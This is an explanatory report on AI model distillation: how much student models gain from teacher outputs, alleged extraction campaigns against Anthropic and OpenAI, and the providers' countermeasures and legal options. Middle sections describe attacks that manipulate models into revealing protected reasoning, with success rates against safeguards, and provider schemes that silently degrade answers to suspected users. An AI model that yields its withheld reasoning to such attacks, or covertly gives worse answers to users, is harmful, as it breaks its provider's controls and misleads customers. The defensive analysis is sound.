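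Several groups have trained versions of the same 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, so their results are fairly comparable. Muennighoff and colleagues collected the scores below, and the last column gives the resulting value of $G$.

| Student | Teacher | Examples | Teacher's AIME score | Student's AIME score | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | none | none | none | 26.7 | none |
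| Sky-T1 | QwQ-32B-Preview | 17,000 | 50.0 | 43.3 | 71% |
| s1, without "Wait" | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 1,000 | 60.0 | 50.0 | 70% |
| Bespoke-32B | R1 | 17,000 | 79.8 | 63.3 | 69% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | R1 | 800,000 | 79.8 | 72.6 | 86% |

The close agreement around 70% is partly luck, because AIME scores are noisy. Still, a fairly small dataset evidently gives a student most of the improvement on this kind of problem, and further gains take much more data. One of R1's two students trained on 47 times as many examples as the other and scored 9 points higher.

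*The Distillation Game* (2026) tested how much of the gain comes from the teachers' reasoning traces. The student was Llama-3.2-3B, a much smaller Meta model, and the teachers were GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash. On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, the student scored 0.8% before training, 3.4% after training on questions and answers alone, and 52 to 55% after training on traces. The score below 1% suggests that the untrained model often failed to give a usable answer, and that some of the gain came from learning the answer format. On MATH, a harder set, the student scored 1% before training, 11% after training on questions and answers alone, and only 12 to 16% after training on traces, probably because it was too weak to make much use of them.

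### Tests unlike the training data

Guha and colleagues kept four tests out of their data experiments, then trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on the final 1.2 million traces. The model's score rose from 8.0% to 53.3% on the 2025 AIME, from 2.0% to 42.7% on HMMT, another maths contest, and from 16.3% to 51.7% on a newer set of coding problems. But its score fell from 12.7% to 10.2% on the multiple-choice part of Humanity's Last Exam, which consists of very hard expert questions.

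The training data was mostly competition maths and code, and the first three tests used new problems of mostly the same kind. Training a student on one subject and testing it on another measures transfer better. Guha and colleagues did this while comparing teachers, training the student on 31,600 answers from QwQ-32B in one subject at a time. The first row of the table averages their separate scores for the untrained student.

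| Training data | Code tests | Maths tests | Science tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.3 | 46.3 | 29.3 |
| Code answers only | 29.5 | 58.7 | 44.6 |
| Maths answers only | 10.9 | 71.6 | 53.2 |

Training on maths answers raised the science score by 24 points, more than training on code answers did, even though the maths set included no science examples. It also lowered the code score by 6 points. The student seems to learn to work through problems carefully, which helps on questions that require calculation, and the science tests contain many of those.

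Student models gain least on tests of knowledge. *AgentArk* (2026), which trained single models on the reasoning of several models working together, found larger gains on familiar tests than on unfamiliar ones. Scores improved least on medical exam questions, which depend on specialised facts and need little reasoning. The 32-billion-parameter student trained on 800,000 examples shows a milder version of the same pattern, closing 86% of the gap to R1 on AIME but 58% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions.

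### Agents and long tasks

By 2026 the experiments had moved on to agentic tasks, such as working in a browser or a terminal. *Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization* (2026) found that 2,322 filtered records of a leading model using websites were enough for a 9-billion-parameter student to beat GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on WebArena, a test of web tasks. The gains carried over to business software and other environments absent from the training data. However, both of the models it beat date from 2024, so the result doesn't show that the student caught up with its teacher.

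Other gains on unfamiliar agent tasks are smaller. In *ActionOPD* (2026), students with 4 and 8 billion parameters learned from the action a teacher chose at each step, not from its wording. They trained in two sets of environments, and their average score on four tests from outside those sets rose by 3.3 to 6.9 points. The larger student's final score was higher with either teacher, and both students scored higher with the stronger teacher.

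*The Tasteful Agent* (2026) shows that testing a student on its training questions can greatly overstate how much it has learned. The researchers trained a student to judge which option to take at decision points in software engineering. On questions from its training set, its accuracy rose from 48.6% to 92.9%. On 390 questions from tasks it had never seen, accuracy rose from 42.7% to 62.4%, averaged over both orders of presenting the options. More than half of the apparent improvement was therefore specific to the training questions. The gain of about 20 points on new tasks is still large. On a stricter score that combines both orders, the student reached 47.9%, compared with 56.9% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

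How much a student would have gained without a teacher matters a lot. *Communicative On-Policy Distillation* (2026) compared a student's gains on long tasks with and without a teacher. The teacher was a stronger model that the student could consult for advice, and the student saw only its text.

| How the student trained | Score |
|---|---|
| Consulted the adviser and practised, with no distillation step | 47.5 |
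| Learned from its own verified successes, with no adviser | 52.1 |
| Imitated the adviser's responses | 55.4 |
| Used the adviser's responses to score its own attempts | 59.8 |

Training the student to imitate the adviser beat training it on its own successes by only 3.3 points. The best method used the same kind of text from the adviser but beat that baseline by 7.7 points, so a developer's skill in using a teacher's answers can matter as much as having them. The trained students also improved on two separate tests of terminal use and software engineering, which they took without the adviser's help. One student with 9 billion parameters came within 0.3 points of a larger model of the same generation.

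### The student's size and the teacher's strength

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) compared R1 with four Qwen2.5 students that DeepSeek had trained on R1's outputs.

| Model | Parameters used per token | AIME | MATH | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| 32B student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| 14B student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
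| 7B student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| 1.5B student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

All four students had the same teacher, so most of the spread in their scores must come from the students. Even the smallest does well on MATH, but its AIME score is about a third of R1's. A developer that looked only at MATH would badly overestimate how much a small model had gained from R1.

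Epoch AI also estimated that distillation reduces the pretraining compute needed to reach a given score several-fold on GPQA and over a hundredfold on MATH. Its tentative guess for a broad range of skills is also several-fold, though it calls the evidence patchy. Epoch AI says in a note that these students learned from R1's full probabilities, which an API customer wouldn't have. But Guha and colleagues describe the training as ordinary supervised fine-tuning on R1's text, which an API customer who could see the traces could also have done.

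A weaker student can gain more than a stronger one. In *AgentArk*, when teacher and student both came from the Qwen3 family, the students with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters consistently gained more than the one with 8 billion, probably because they had more room to improve.

Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues, in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, looked for a general rule. They trained teachers and students of 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters on up to 512 billion tokens, and found that they could predict a student's loss, which measures how badly it predicts text. In simplified form, the relation is

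$$L_{\text{student}} = L_{\text{teacher}} + \Delta(N, D, L_{\text{teacher}})$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters in the student, $D$ is the number of tokens it trains on, and $\Delta$ is the extra loss from imitating the teacher imperfectly. The teacher's own size and training data matter only through its loss. A bigger student or more data makes $\Delta$ smaller.

A better teacher lowers the first term but is harder to imitate, which raises $\Delta$. Once the teacher is too far ahead of what the student can learn, $\Delta$ grows faster than the teacher's loss falls, and the student ends up worse than it would with a weaker teacher. This may partly explain why a 7-billion-parameter student did better with QwQ-32B as its teacher than with R1, although the style of the traces could also be the reason.

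The relation also shows when distillation is worth the money. A developer that has to train a teacher just to produce one student usually does better to train the student directly. Distillation is worthwhile when the teacher already exists or will serve many students, though ordinary training catches up with enough data and compute. A developer that distills a rival's model through an API is using an existing teacher, which the rival paid to train.

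The exact numbers in *Distillation Scaling Laws* don't apply to the DeepSeek case. The paper's student models learned from the teacher's full next-token probabilities during pretraining, not from finished answers, and its scaling law predicts loss on ordinary text, which is a poor guide to AIME scores.

### Distillation compared with reinforcement learning

*DeepSeek-R1* reports the most relevant comparison, which DeepSeek ran on a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model. The model scored 47.0% on AIME after more than 10,000 steps of RL with no teacher. The same base model scored 72.6% after supervised fine-tuning on 800,000 of R1's examples, with no RL. For a model of this size, learning from a strong teacher raised the score about 26 points more than RL did, and it took much less computing.

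But V3's 671-billion-parameter base model reached 77.9% on AIME through RL alone, and the finished R1, which also learned from example answers, reached 79.8%, so the examples added very little. A teacher therefore helps far more when the student can't get far by itself.

The reason is that RL needs some successes to build on. DeepSeek had the model make 16 attempts at each problem. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, the chance that at least one succeeds is

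$$1 - (1 - p)^{16}$$

A model with a 1% chance of solving a problem per attempt has only a 15% chance of solving it at least once in 16 attempts, so it learns nothing from most problems during reinforcement learning (RL). If distillation raises the chance per attempt to 20%, the chance of at least one success rises to 97%. A modest number of the teacher's reasoning traces can therefore make RL effective where it was nearly useless, and the developer can run the RL without sending the teacher another request.

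Results on 7-billion-parameter models fit this account. DeepSeek's early attempts to train models of this size with RL alone had achieved little. Two other groups started from the 7-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had distilled from R1 and trained it further with RL, one on 57,000 problems and the other on 119,000. In Guha and colleagues' tests, the distilled model averaged 42.9 across twelve benchmarks, and the two further-trained models averaged 52.9 and 51.6. On the 2024 AIME, the distilled model scored 51.3%, and the further-trained models scored 71.0% and 68.3%.

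This also explains why it matters whether a program can check the answers. Checkable answers let the student keep improving after the distillation ends. They matter less for filtering the teacher's text, since the *s1* student learned well from traces that were nearly half wrong. In an area such as legal advice or literary translation, the developer would need a model or a person to grade every attempt, and the student would probably stay closer to what it had copied.

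### Can a student surpass its teacher?

Gudibande and colleagues wrote that imitation models are "roughly upper-bounded" by the model they copy, and Huang and colleagues likewise described a ceiling. None of the students in the AIME comparison outscored its teacher. But the ceiling describes only plain copying well, and developers rarely rely on copying alone.

A student model can train on a selection of answers that is better than the teacher's average. A teacher that solves a problem 30% of the time has a 94% chance of solving it at least once in eight attempts. If the student trains only on the successes, it may learn to do in one attempt what took the teacher several. R1-Zero scored 77.9% on AIME with single attempts and 86.7% when researchers took the most common of 16 answers, which shows how much room there is for such a gain.

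One stage of R1's training suggests that a student can outperform its teacher. DeepSeek's Dev3 model learned most of its reasoning from checked answers that Dev2 had written, and it scored 78.1% on AIME to Dev2's 74.0%. The gap is only about one problem in 30, but model size can't explain it because both models started from V3's base model. Guha and colleagues also report a student that overtook its teacher at legal reasoning, but they say it is an open question whether students usually overtake their teachers or level off.

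A student can also keep training without its teacher. *Towards Thinking-Optimal Scaling of Test-Time Compute for LLM Reasoning* (2025) describes a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model that started from 1,300 seed examples and then trained on the shortest of its own correct answers. Other groups had distilled two models from larger sets of examples, and this model beat both on every test except AIME, where one of them was slightly ahead. Reinforcement learning uses no teacher, so the student's final score isn't tied to the teacher's.

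A student model can't copy a solution that the teacher never produces. To surpass the teacher on such problems, a developer needs its own base model, computing power and training methods, and a company with all three is already a serious competitor.

### From small students to a frontier developer

No one has published a measurement of how much capability a frontier model gained from a teacher's answers. CNAS estimates that the necessary training runs would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Outside analysts also don't have the developer's base model, its training data or the distilled text.

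The published gains probably overstate what a strong developer would get, because most of the students started far behind their teachers. Closing 70% of a 33-point gap gains the student 23 points, but closing 70% of a 5-point gap gains it only 3.5. Strong developers also have good traces from their own models. They tune their students for the skills that popular benchmarks measure, so a high score may hide weaknesses elsewhere. Epoch AI raises this concern about distilled models in particular.

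A company with a better base model may also gain more than the small experiments show, because it can learn from harder material and run far more RL afterwards. CNAS argues that the gains compound, because a model that solves more problems after fine-tuning learns from more advanced attempts during RL, and the developer can use the results in the next model's pretraining. This is plausible, but CNAS doesn't measure how large the effect is.

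Lambert thinks distillation helps most when a developer moves into a new area. His example is CritPt, a physics benchmark on which American labs are far ahead. A first set of answers from a leading model would get the developer started, but it would still need more data, filtering and extensive RL. He also thinks the overall benefit is shrinking as RL accounts for more of a model's final performance. But Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) finds that frontier developers use distillation widely in post-training, so they evidently still consider it worth doing. Developers that own the teacher, though, can use its full probabilities as well as its answers.

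By training on a teacher's answers, a developer as capable as DeepSeek was in late 2024 would most likely save time and computing on skills it could have built anyway. The saving could be large on tasks where its own model failed almost every attempt, since a few thousand good traces might be enough to get reinforcement learning started. It was probably small in competition maths, which R1-Zero learned without a teacher.

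## What limits the leak: volume, price, hidden reasoning and blocking

A provider that wants to stop a rival from training on its model's answers can raise its prices, cap usage, hide or alter part of the output, or close the accounts that collect it. Whether higher prices and usage caps can work depends on how much text the rival needs.

### How many tokens the campaigns collected

Anthropic counts exchanges, but developers pay for tokens and train on them. Nathan Lambert estimated that the 16 million exchanges Anthropic alleged in February 2026 contained 150 to 400 billion tokens, according to CNAS. That is about 9,400 to 25,000 tokens per exchange. The table applies this range to each company's count and prices every token at $15 per million, Anthropic's price at the time for output from its mid-range Claude Sonnet models.

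| Company | Exchanges alleged in February 2026 | Estimated tokens | Cost at $15 per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 1.4 to 3.8 billion | $21,000 to $56,000 |
| Moonshot AI | 3.4 million | 32 to 85 billion | $480,000 to $1.3 million |
| MiniMax | 13 million | 122 to 325 billion | $1.8 million to $4.9 million |

The actual bill for Sonnet would have been lower because input tokens cost only $3 per million. Output from the larger Opus models cost $25 per million, which would raise the figures by two thirds.

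DeepSeek's row is the least certain because the range is an average for all three companies, and MiniMax sent about four fifths of the exchanges. MiniMax was targeting coding and tool use, where a request can include long files and a long history. DeepSeek's requests for reasoning and grades may have been much shorter.

For comparison, CNAS cites an Epoch AI estimate that R1's supervised fine-tuning used 6.4 billion tokens. DeepSeek's later figures imply a little under 4.4 billion. So the exchanges that Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek contained between a fifth and nine tenths as much text as R1's fine-tuning data. This only gives a sense of scale, since the exchanges may have come after R1.

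CNAS makes DeepSeek's share look far bigger by dividing Lambert's total equally among the three companies. It finds that each share exceeds R1's dataset "by orders of magnitude", but an equal share would be 50 to 133 billion tokens, or 8 to 21 times R1's dataset, which is about one order of magnitude. DeepSeek also sent only about 1% of the exchanges, so giving it a third overstates its share by a factor of roughly 36. CNAS's claim is much closer to correct for MiniMax, whose estimated total is 19 to 51 times R1's dataset.

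By July 2026, Anthropic had attributed 12.1 million exchanges over two weeks to DeepSeek. At the same number of tokens per exchange, that would come to 113 to 303 billion tokens, though it is unclear how much of that DeepSeek trained on.

### Why price hardly matters

In late 2024 OpenAI charged $10 per million output tokens for GPT-4o and $60 for o1. A dataset of 6.4 billion tokens would have cost $64,000 from GPT-4o, or $384,000 from o1 if o1 had shown its reasoning. These amounts are 1% and 7% of V3's $5.576 million training cost. If the developer threw away three answers for every one it kept, the percentages would rise to 5% and 28%.

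When the US agencies called the $5.6 million figure misleading, they left open how much buying a dataset of this size would have added to V3's bill. At list prices, it would have added something but wouldn't have changed the order of magnitude. The main expense was building the teacher model, which the rival paid for.

Distillers may also have paid less than list price. According to the NSA, CISA and FBI advisory, Chinese companies saved money by buying premium subscriptions in bulk and sharing them among teams of developers. The think tank IAPS calls the expected cost trivial compared with the value of what the companies extracted in its report *AI Distillation Attacks*. Nobody has measured that value, but the cost is small enough that even a modest gain would justify it.

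Raising prices would drive away ordinary customers long before it drove away a well-funded rival. For 6.4 billion tokens to cost $50 million, a provider would have to charge about $7,800 per million, over 500 times the Sonnet price. A 2,000-token answer would then cost more than $15.

A dataset like this is also tiny compared with normal traffic. OpenAI said in October 2025 that its API was handling about 6 billion tokens a minute, so it processed as much text as R1's entire fine-tuning dataset roughly every minute. A provider therefore can't find a distiller by looking for a rise in total usage.

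### Usage caps

A cap on how much each account can request in a given time stops a rival from collecting everything quickly through one account. Caps matter most for subscriptions, which charge a fixed price however much the customer uses.

Anthropic's February figures show why usage caps are weak when exchanges are spread across many accounts. The 16 million exchanges it reported came from about 24,000 accounts, or roughly 670 each. At Lambert's range, that is 6 to 17 million tokens per account, worth at most $250 at the Sonnet output price. A cap low enough to prevent this would also stop many programmers from using the model for ordinary work.

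The cap would have to be even lower to block the collection of a small, well-chosen dataset. The *s1* student model got most of its improvement from 1,000 examples, so even an account that looks legitimate could collect enough for a similar experiment.

Caps work better when they respond to behaviour. The agencies advise providers to watch for new accounts that go straight to maximum usage and for subscriptions with far more traffic than one person would generate. Anthropic now tightens the limits on accounts that keep trying to extract reasoning, according to 许's *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. Since 24 September 2026 it has also charged for requests that its safeguards block, provided the safeguard blocks fewer than 0.1% of legitimate requests. Failed attempts therefore cost money, but honest customers also pay for requests blocked by mistake. Tokens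 are so cheap that the charge probably deters a serious developer less than the lost time does.

### Regional bans and identity checks

Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad. It said in February that it had also tightened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, because people most often used those routes to set up fraudulent accounts.

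Such a ban reliably keeps out customers who follow the rules. For example, a Chinese hospital that wanted Claude to summarise patient notes would lose access even though it had no plans to train a model. Students and start-ups elsewhere have to prove who they are.

Blocking has done much less to keep out the companies it was meant for. Resellers and shared accounts kept access open throughout the period the allegations cover, and CNAS describes reselling as a mature business with a broad customer base. The busiest seller of Claude API access it found on Chinese online marketplaces had completed over 50,000 transactions. Another reseller, CloseAI, lists the cost of bans among its operating expenses and claims Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent as clients.

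The ban may even have made distillers harder to find. Many of the resellers' customers want Claude for everyday coding, translation or drafting, and the ban leaves them few other ways to get it. Their payments support the resellers, and their requests arrive mixed with the distillers'. CNAS says that providers can't reliably tell such mixed traffic from normal use.

IAPS points out that resellers have little reason to help, since their income rises with volume. Some intermediaries are legitimate, however. Routing services such as OpenRouter let app developers reach many companies' models through one connection, and the developers may not know that this also hides their identity from the models' providers.

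OpenAI has started to regulate these intermediaries itself. Since 20 November 2026, anyone who runs a service that connects third parties directly to its models has needed OpenAI's prior review and approval. Companies that only build the models into a feature of their own app are exempt, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表 攻撃の成功率は社内試験で54％から0.2％に* (2026), a Japanese news report. The rule lets OpenAI hold known routers responsible for their customers, but it seems unlikely to affect resellers who already use false accounts.

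### Hiding the reasoning

Providers can also withhold valuable text, such as the model's full reasoning. OpenAI and Anthropic generally show customers a summary instead, and in autumn 2026 both companies published experiments on how much protection this gives.

Each company trained student models on its own model's work, giving some students the full traces and others only summaries. Anthropic used traces from Claude Opus 4.8 and tested its students on SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repair tasks. OpenAI used coding and defensive security work by a GPT-6 Astra-class model. It tested its students on SEC-bench Pro, which covers security tasks, and ExploitBench, which measures how far a model can exploit known flaws in software such as browsers. The scores come from 许 and 日本時事新聞.

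| Test | Trained on summaries | Trained on full traces | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 71.8% | 80.4% | 8.6 |
| ExploitBench, before RL | 13.9% | 20.3% | 6.4 |
| ExploitBench, after RL | 26.2% | 36.0% | 9.8 |
| SEC-bench Pro, before RL | 1.5% | 13.3% | 11.8 |
| SEC-bench Pro, after RL | 30.6% | 38.4% | 7.8 |

Full traces were clearly more useful for training. But on SEC-bench Pro, the student trained on summaries could do almost nothing at first, then scored 30.6% after a light round of RL. A developer with the computing power for RL can make up for much of what the summaries leave out, at least on tasks with checkable answers.

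The OpenAI scores in the table also come from the setting with the highest token limit, about 520,000 per problem. When OpenAI cut the limit to about 16,000 tokens after RL, the student trained on summaries scored 18.0% on ExploitBench, while the one trained on full traces scored 13.6%. Students trained on full traces probably write longer reasoning and run out of tokens. OpenAI still concluded that protecting the traces limits how much capability a rival can take, and said it would test other students and training methods.

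These comparisons show only what a rival loses when the provider releases summaries and hides the rest of the reasoning. They can't show a student's total gain from the summaries, because that would require comparing it with a student trained without the teacher.

Hiding the reasoning also hurts honest customers. O’Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, objects that customers pay for the reasoning tokens and need them to follow complex automated processes. The reasoning is often the first sign that an agent has stopped following instructions, so customers who can't read it may notice only after the agent has done damage. This is a serious drawback, and it grows as customers leave agents to work on their own for longer.

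### Keeping hidden reasoning hidden

A model can sometimes reveal reasoning that the provider meant to withhold. OpenAI described a campaign, first seen in early July 2026, in which operators manipulated interactions with the model to make it reproduce protected reasoning. They didn't break OpenAI's encryption or get into its databases. Over two days in late July, more than 4,000 users sent 16,000 such requests, though OpenAI counted attempts, not successes.

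OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published on 20 November, describes its response. The company trains the model to refuse attempts to extract its reasoning, and uses one classifier to check incoming requests and another to check outputs. The API also ties each piece of reasoning to the conversation that produced it and discards it if anyone rewrites an earlier part of that conversation.

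OpenAI tested its safeguards with six attacking models that had only an outside customer's access and changed tactics during the attacks. Webindia123's *OpenAI strengthens safeguards against AI model distillation* (2026) gives the average success rates.

| What the attacker tried to extract | GPT-6 Astra, original safeguards | GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning from an earlier request | 54.0% | 0.2% |
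| Reasoning from the current request | 22.9% | 0.9% |

If each of the 16,000 requests in July had been one attack on reasoning from an earlier request, about 8,600 would have succeeded at a 54.0% success rate, and 32 at 0.2%. A cold start like R1's would need fewer than 8,600 successes, but 32 would be close to useless.

The test has limits. OpenAI ran it on its own product, and the two columns differ in both the model and the safeguards. A rival company with skilled staff and months to work may find a weakness that six attacking models missed, and could then use it thousands of times.

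This protection also causes problems for developers. Many programs shorten or rewrite long conversations to save tokens, and with the new models this can discard the reasoning that came after the edited part. The model then has to reason again, which costs more, takes longer and may produce a worse answer. OpenAI advises developers to add to the history without changing it, or to use its own compression tool.

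Anthropic made similar changes a little earlier. API accounts created after 31 August 2026 can't edit the conversation history that its newest models work from, and older Claude models can't read the reasoning of newer ones. *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026), which Anthropic published on 12 October, reported early evidence that the company's new methods had cut the data harvested by distillers by around 90 to 99%.

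Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) quotes a more specific claim from Anthropic, that the number of "reasoning tokens extracted by distillers" was 10 to 100 times lower than before. Reasoning tokens don't include finished answers, grades or new training problems, so a distiller could lose nearly all of Claude's hidden reasoning and still collect the rest. The figure also covers only the extraction that Anthropic detects.

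Even so, a reduction of this size on a live service is the best evidence so far that any safeguard works against actual distillers. Its importance depends on how much they were taking. If a company had been extracting 100 billion tokens of reasoning, a 90% cut would leave it 10 billion, more than R1's entire fine-tuning data, and a 99% cut would leave it 1 billion. If it had been extracting only 1 billion, a 99% cut would leave it 10 million, about the size of the *s1* dataset.

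### Detecting coordinated accounts

A reseller can hide who the customer is, but the provider can still read the customer's prompt, because the prompt has to reach the model.

A single request rarely reveals distillation. Anthropic published an example prompt that asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and support its insights with complete reasoning, which a legitimate consultant might also write. The prompt becomes suspicious when hundreds of accounts send tens of thousands of variations, all aimed at the same narrow skill. Anthropic and OpenAI therefore look for links between accounts and close whole groups at once.

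OpenAI said that it takes action against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week, and that the pace rose sharply over the summer of 2026. Anthropic has banned tens of thousands of accounts, some within two hours of the start of an attack. These counts measure enforcement activity. If resellers can replace accounts quickly, the number of bans can rise while the flow of data also grows.

Anthropic's early work on detection doesn't seem to have reduced the flow. In February, Anthropic announced its detection systems and reported 150,000 exchanges from DeepSeek. Five months later it counted about 80 times as many from DeepSeek in two weeks, though better detection could account for some of the increase.

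The main harm to honest customers is wrongful blocking. Anthropic reports that its reasoning classifiers wrongly block fewer than 0.1% of legitimate requests, but the share of blocked requests that are legitimate also depends on how rare distillation is. In the invented examples below, the classifier catches 95% of extraction attempts and wrongly blocks exactly 0.1% of everything else.

| Share of requests that are extraction attempts | Attempts blocked per million requests | Legitimate requests blocked per million | Share of blocked requests that are legitimate |
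|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 9,500 | 990 | 9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 950 | 999 | 51% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 95 | 1,000 | 91% |

A provider could accept the result in the last row if a block only made the customer rephrase the question. Closing an account on that evidence would be much harder to justify, which is one reason to look for patterns across many requests first. OpenAI's November document gives no false-positive rate, so outsiders can't judge how many legitimate customers its stricter safeguards affect.

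Blocking distillers also costs the provider revenue. Anthropic said it gave up meaningful income on trillions of tokens by turning them away. At early-2026 Sonnet prices, a trillion tokens would bring in $3 million to $15 million, depending on the mix of input and output. Anthropic acknowledged that the industry's incentives often discourage blocking, because distillers are paying customers and defences are expensive.

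### Sharing signals between companies

Distillers spread their requests over several providers and clouds, so each company sees only part of a campaign. The problem is worse for models sold through cloud services. When a customer uses Claude through Amazon Web Services, the request goes to Amazon, which promises not to share customers' inputs or the model's outputs with the model's developer. This keeps a law firm's documents confidential, but it also prevents the developer from seeing a distiller's requests.

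Cooperation helped OpenAI investigate the suspicious accounts of 2024 and helped Anthropic confirm some of its attributions. OpenAI also shares signs of distillation with other providers. But nobody has published an estimate of how much distillation this sharing has prevented.

CNAS blames the slow progress partly on US law. Rival companies may worry that exchanging customer information could violate antitrust rules, and the Stored Communications Act restricts when a provider can disclose customers' records and messages. CNAS wants the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission to confirm that companies may share account indicators, network origins and behaviour patterns, as long as they leave out message content and legitimate users' personal details.

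It also proposes a shared database of hashed prompts, modelled on one that technology companies use to remove terrorist material. A hash is a short code computed from a text, and two companies can compare codes without showing each other the text. But with an ordinary hash, changing one word changes the whole code. Distillers send many variations of the same request, so the database would need hashes that stay similar when the texts are similar. These hashes reveal more about what customers wrote.

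### Altering the answers

A provider that suspects an account of distillation can leave it open and make its answers less useful for training. This could hurt the distiller more than a ban, because they may train on the degraded answers instead of switching to a new account.

Crudely spoiling a model's outputs probably wouldn't achieve much. A program can filter out wrong answers to maths problems, and the *s1* student model learned well even without such a filter. To do real harm, the changes have to interfere with what the student learns from the text.

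Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University proposed a way to do this in 2025, called antidistillation sampling. Normally a model picks its next token $k$ with probability $q(k)$. Under their method, at an ordinary temperature of 1, it picks with probability

$$r(k) = \frac{q(k)\, e^{\lambda \Delta(k)}}{\sum_j q(j)\, e^{\lambda \Delta(j)}}$$

Here $\Delta(k)$ estimates how much worse a student would perform after training on token $k$. The provider can't test this on the rival's model, so it uses a small stand-in model of its own. The number $\lambda$ sets the strength, and at $\lambda = 0$ the model behaves normally.

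Suppose the model is choosing between two tokens, and one would harm a student more, by enough to make its $\lambda\Delta$ larger by 1. If the two tokens were equally likely, the more harmful one's probability rises from 50% to 73%. If the other token had a 99% probability, the more harmful one's probability rises only from 1% to about 3%. So the method mostly changes choices that hardly affect the answer. But a long trace contains thousands of choices, and small pushes towards the wrong token can add up.

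In the researchers' tests on maths problems, students learned less from these traces than from ordinary ones when the teacher's accuracy was about the same. A stronger setting hurts the student more but also lowers the teacher's accuracy, so customers get worse answers. The provider also has to run the stand-in model for every token. It's an open question how well scores from a small stand-in predict the effect on a much larger model that a rival trains in its own way.

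The US agencies similarly advised providers in September 2026 to alter their responses subtly when they suspect distillation, so that the companies doing it gain less. They gave no measurement of how well this works. It may not work well, because the Chinese companies run sophisticated quality checks to detect such countermeasures, according to the agencies' own advisory.

A stronger objection is that secretly degrading answers can hurt honest customers. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* points out that the agencies advised companies to do this to people they merely suspect, and that every false positive is an ordinary customer who gets worse answers with no way of knowing. Someone whose request is blocked can complain or try another model, but a business that acts on a subtly worse answer may never learn why things went wrong.

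When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it said that some requests for help developing competing models would trigger safeguards that make the model less effective without telling the user. It expected these safeguards to affect about 0.03% of traffic, according to a statement quoted by Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI. Willison believed this was the first time Anthropic had announced silent interventions like these. Anthropic's safeguards against distillation remained visible to the user.

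### The move to GPT-6 Astra

One company's safeguards can work without reducing the total leak, because a distiller can switch to another provider. Anthropic warned of this when it published its October results.

On 28 October 2026, The Information's *OpenAI’s Astra Model Becomes Top Distillation Target for China’s AI Labs* reported that DeepSeek and Moonshot had used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in early September, to train new models. The report cited people with direct knowledge of the matter and said the companies had relied heavily on Astra's outputs, according to Deccan Chronicle's *DeepSeek, Moonshot Used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra To Train Latest Models* (2026). It identified the new models as DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash 1017, launched on 17 October, and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, released a few days later.

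IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* (2026) notes that the allegations rest largely on anonymous sources and statements from American providers, with no public technical evidence. If the sources are right, the report supports the claims that the companies collected Astra's outputs and trained on them. It also says the models benefited, but does not measure the benefit.

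The timing fits a move from Claude to Astra. Anthropic began restricting new API accounts at the end of August, and Astra came out days later. In a later test by OpenAI, more than half of the attacks on earlier reasoning succeeded against Astra's original safeguards. But the labs may have wanted Astra anyway, because it was OpenAI's strongest model yet. MiniMax, for example, had switched to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release, even though nobody had blocked its access to the old one.

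OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, with much stronger safeguards, on 17 November, and began adding some of the improvements to the original Astra. No provider has yet reported what the distillers did next, and no one has counted the traffic across all the American companies. The 90 to 99% fall that Anthropic measured could therefore be a real loss to the Chinese labs, or they could mostly have switched to other providers.

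## Theft, breach of contract or normal practice

US officials describe the collection of outputs from American models as theft, while the Chinese government calls distillation normal practice. A court would need a more specific claim. A provider could sue under several areas of US law, each requiring different proof of what DeepSeek did.

| Legal claim | Proof that DeepSeek collected outputs | Proof that it trained on them | Proof that it gained from them |
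|---|---|---|---|
| Breach of contract | Needed | Needed only under the ban on competing models | Helps with damages |
| Copyright | Needed | Not needed | Helps with damages |
| Trade secrets | Needed | Not needed if DeepSeek obtained secrets by deception | Helps with damages |
| Computer fraud | Needed, along with proof that it had no right of access | Not needed | Not needed |

OpenAI might win using its own logs, without DeepSeek's training records. It would have more trouble proving that it owned the text its models produced, or that the text was secret, and then collecting any money from a company in Hangzhou.

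### Breach of contract

*Is AI Distillation By DeepSeek IP Theft?* (2025), an article by lawyers at the American firm Winston & Strawn, presents contract law as a more promising basis for a claim than intellectual property law. OpenAI's terms prohibited automated extraction and the use of output to build competing models, and OpenAI wouldn't have to own the output to enforce them.

But a contract binds only the people who agreed to it. OpenAI would have to prove who was behind each alias and that they were acting for DeepSeek. A company that bought the text from a data vendor, as Anthropic says SenseTime did, may never have agreed to the provider's terms.

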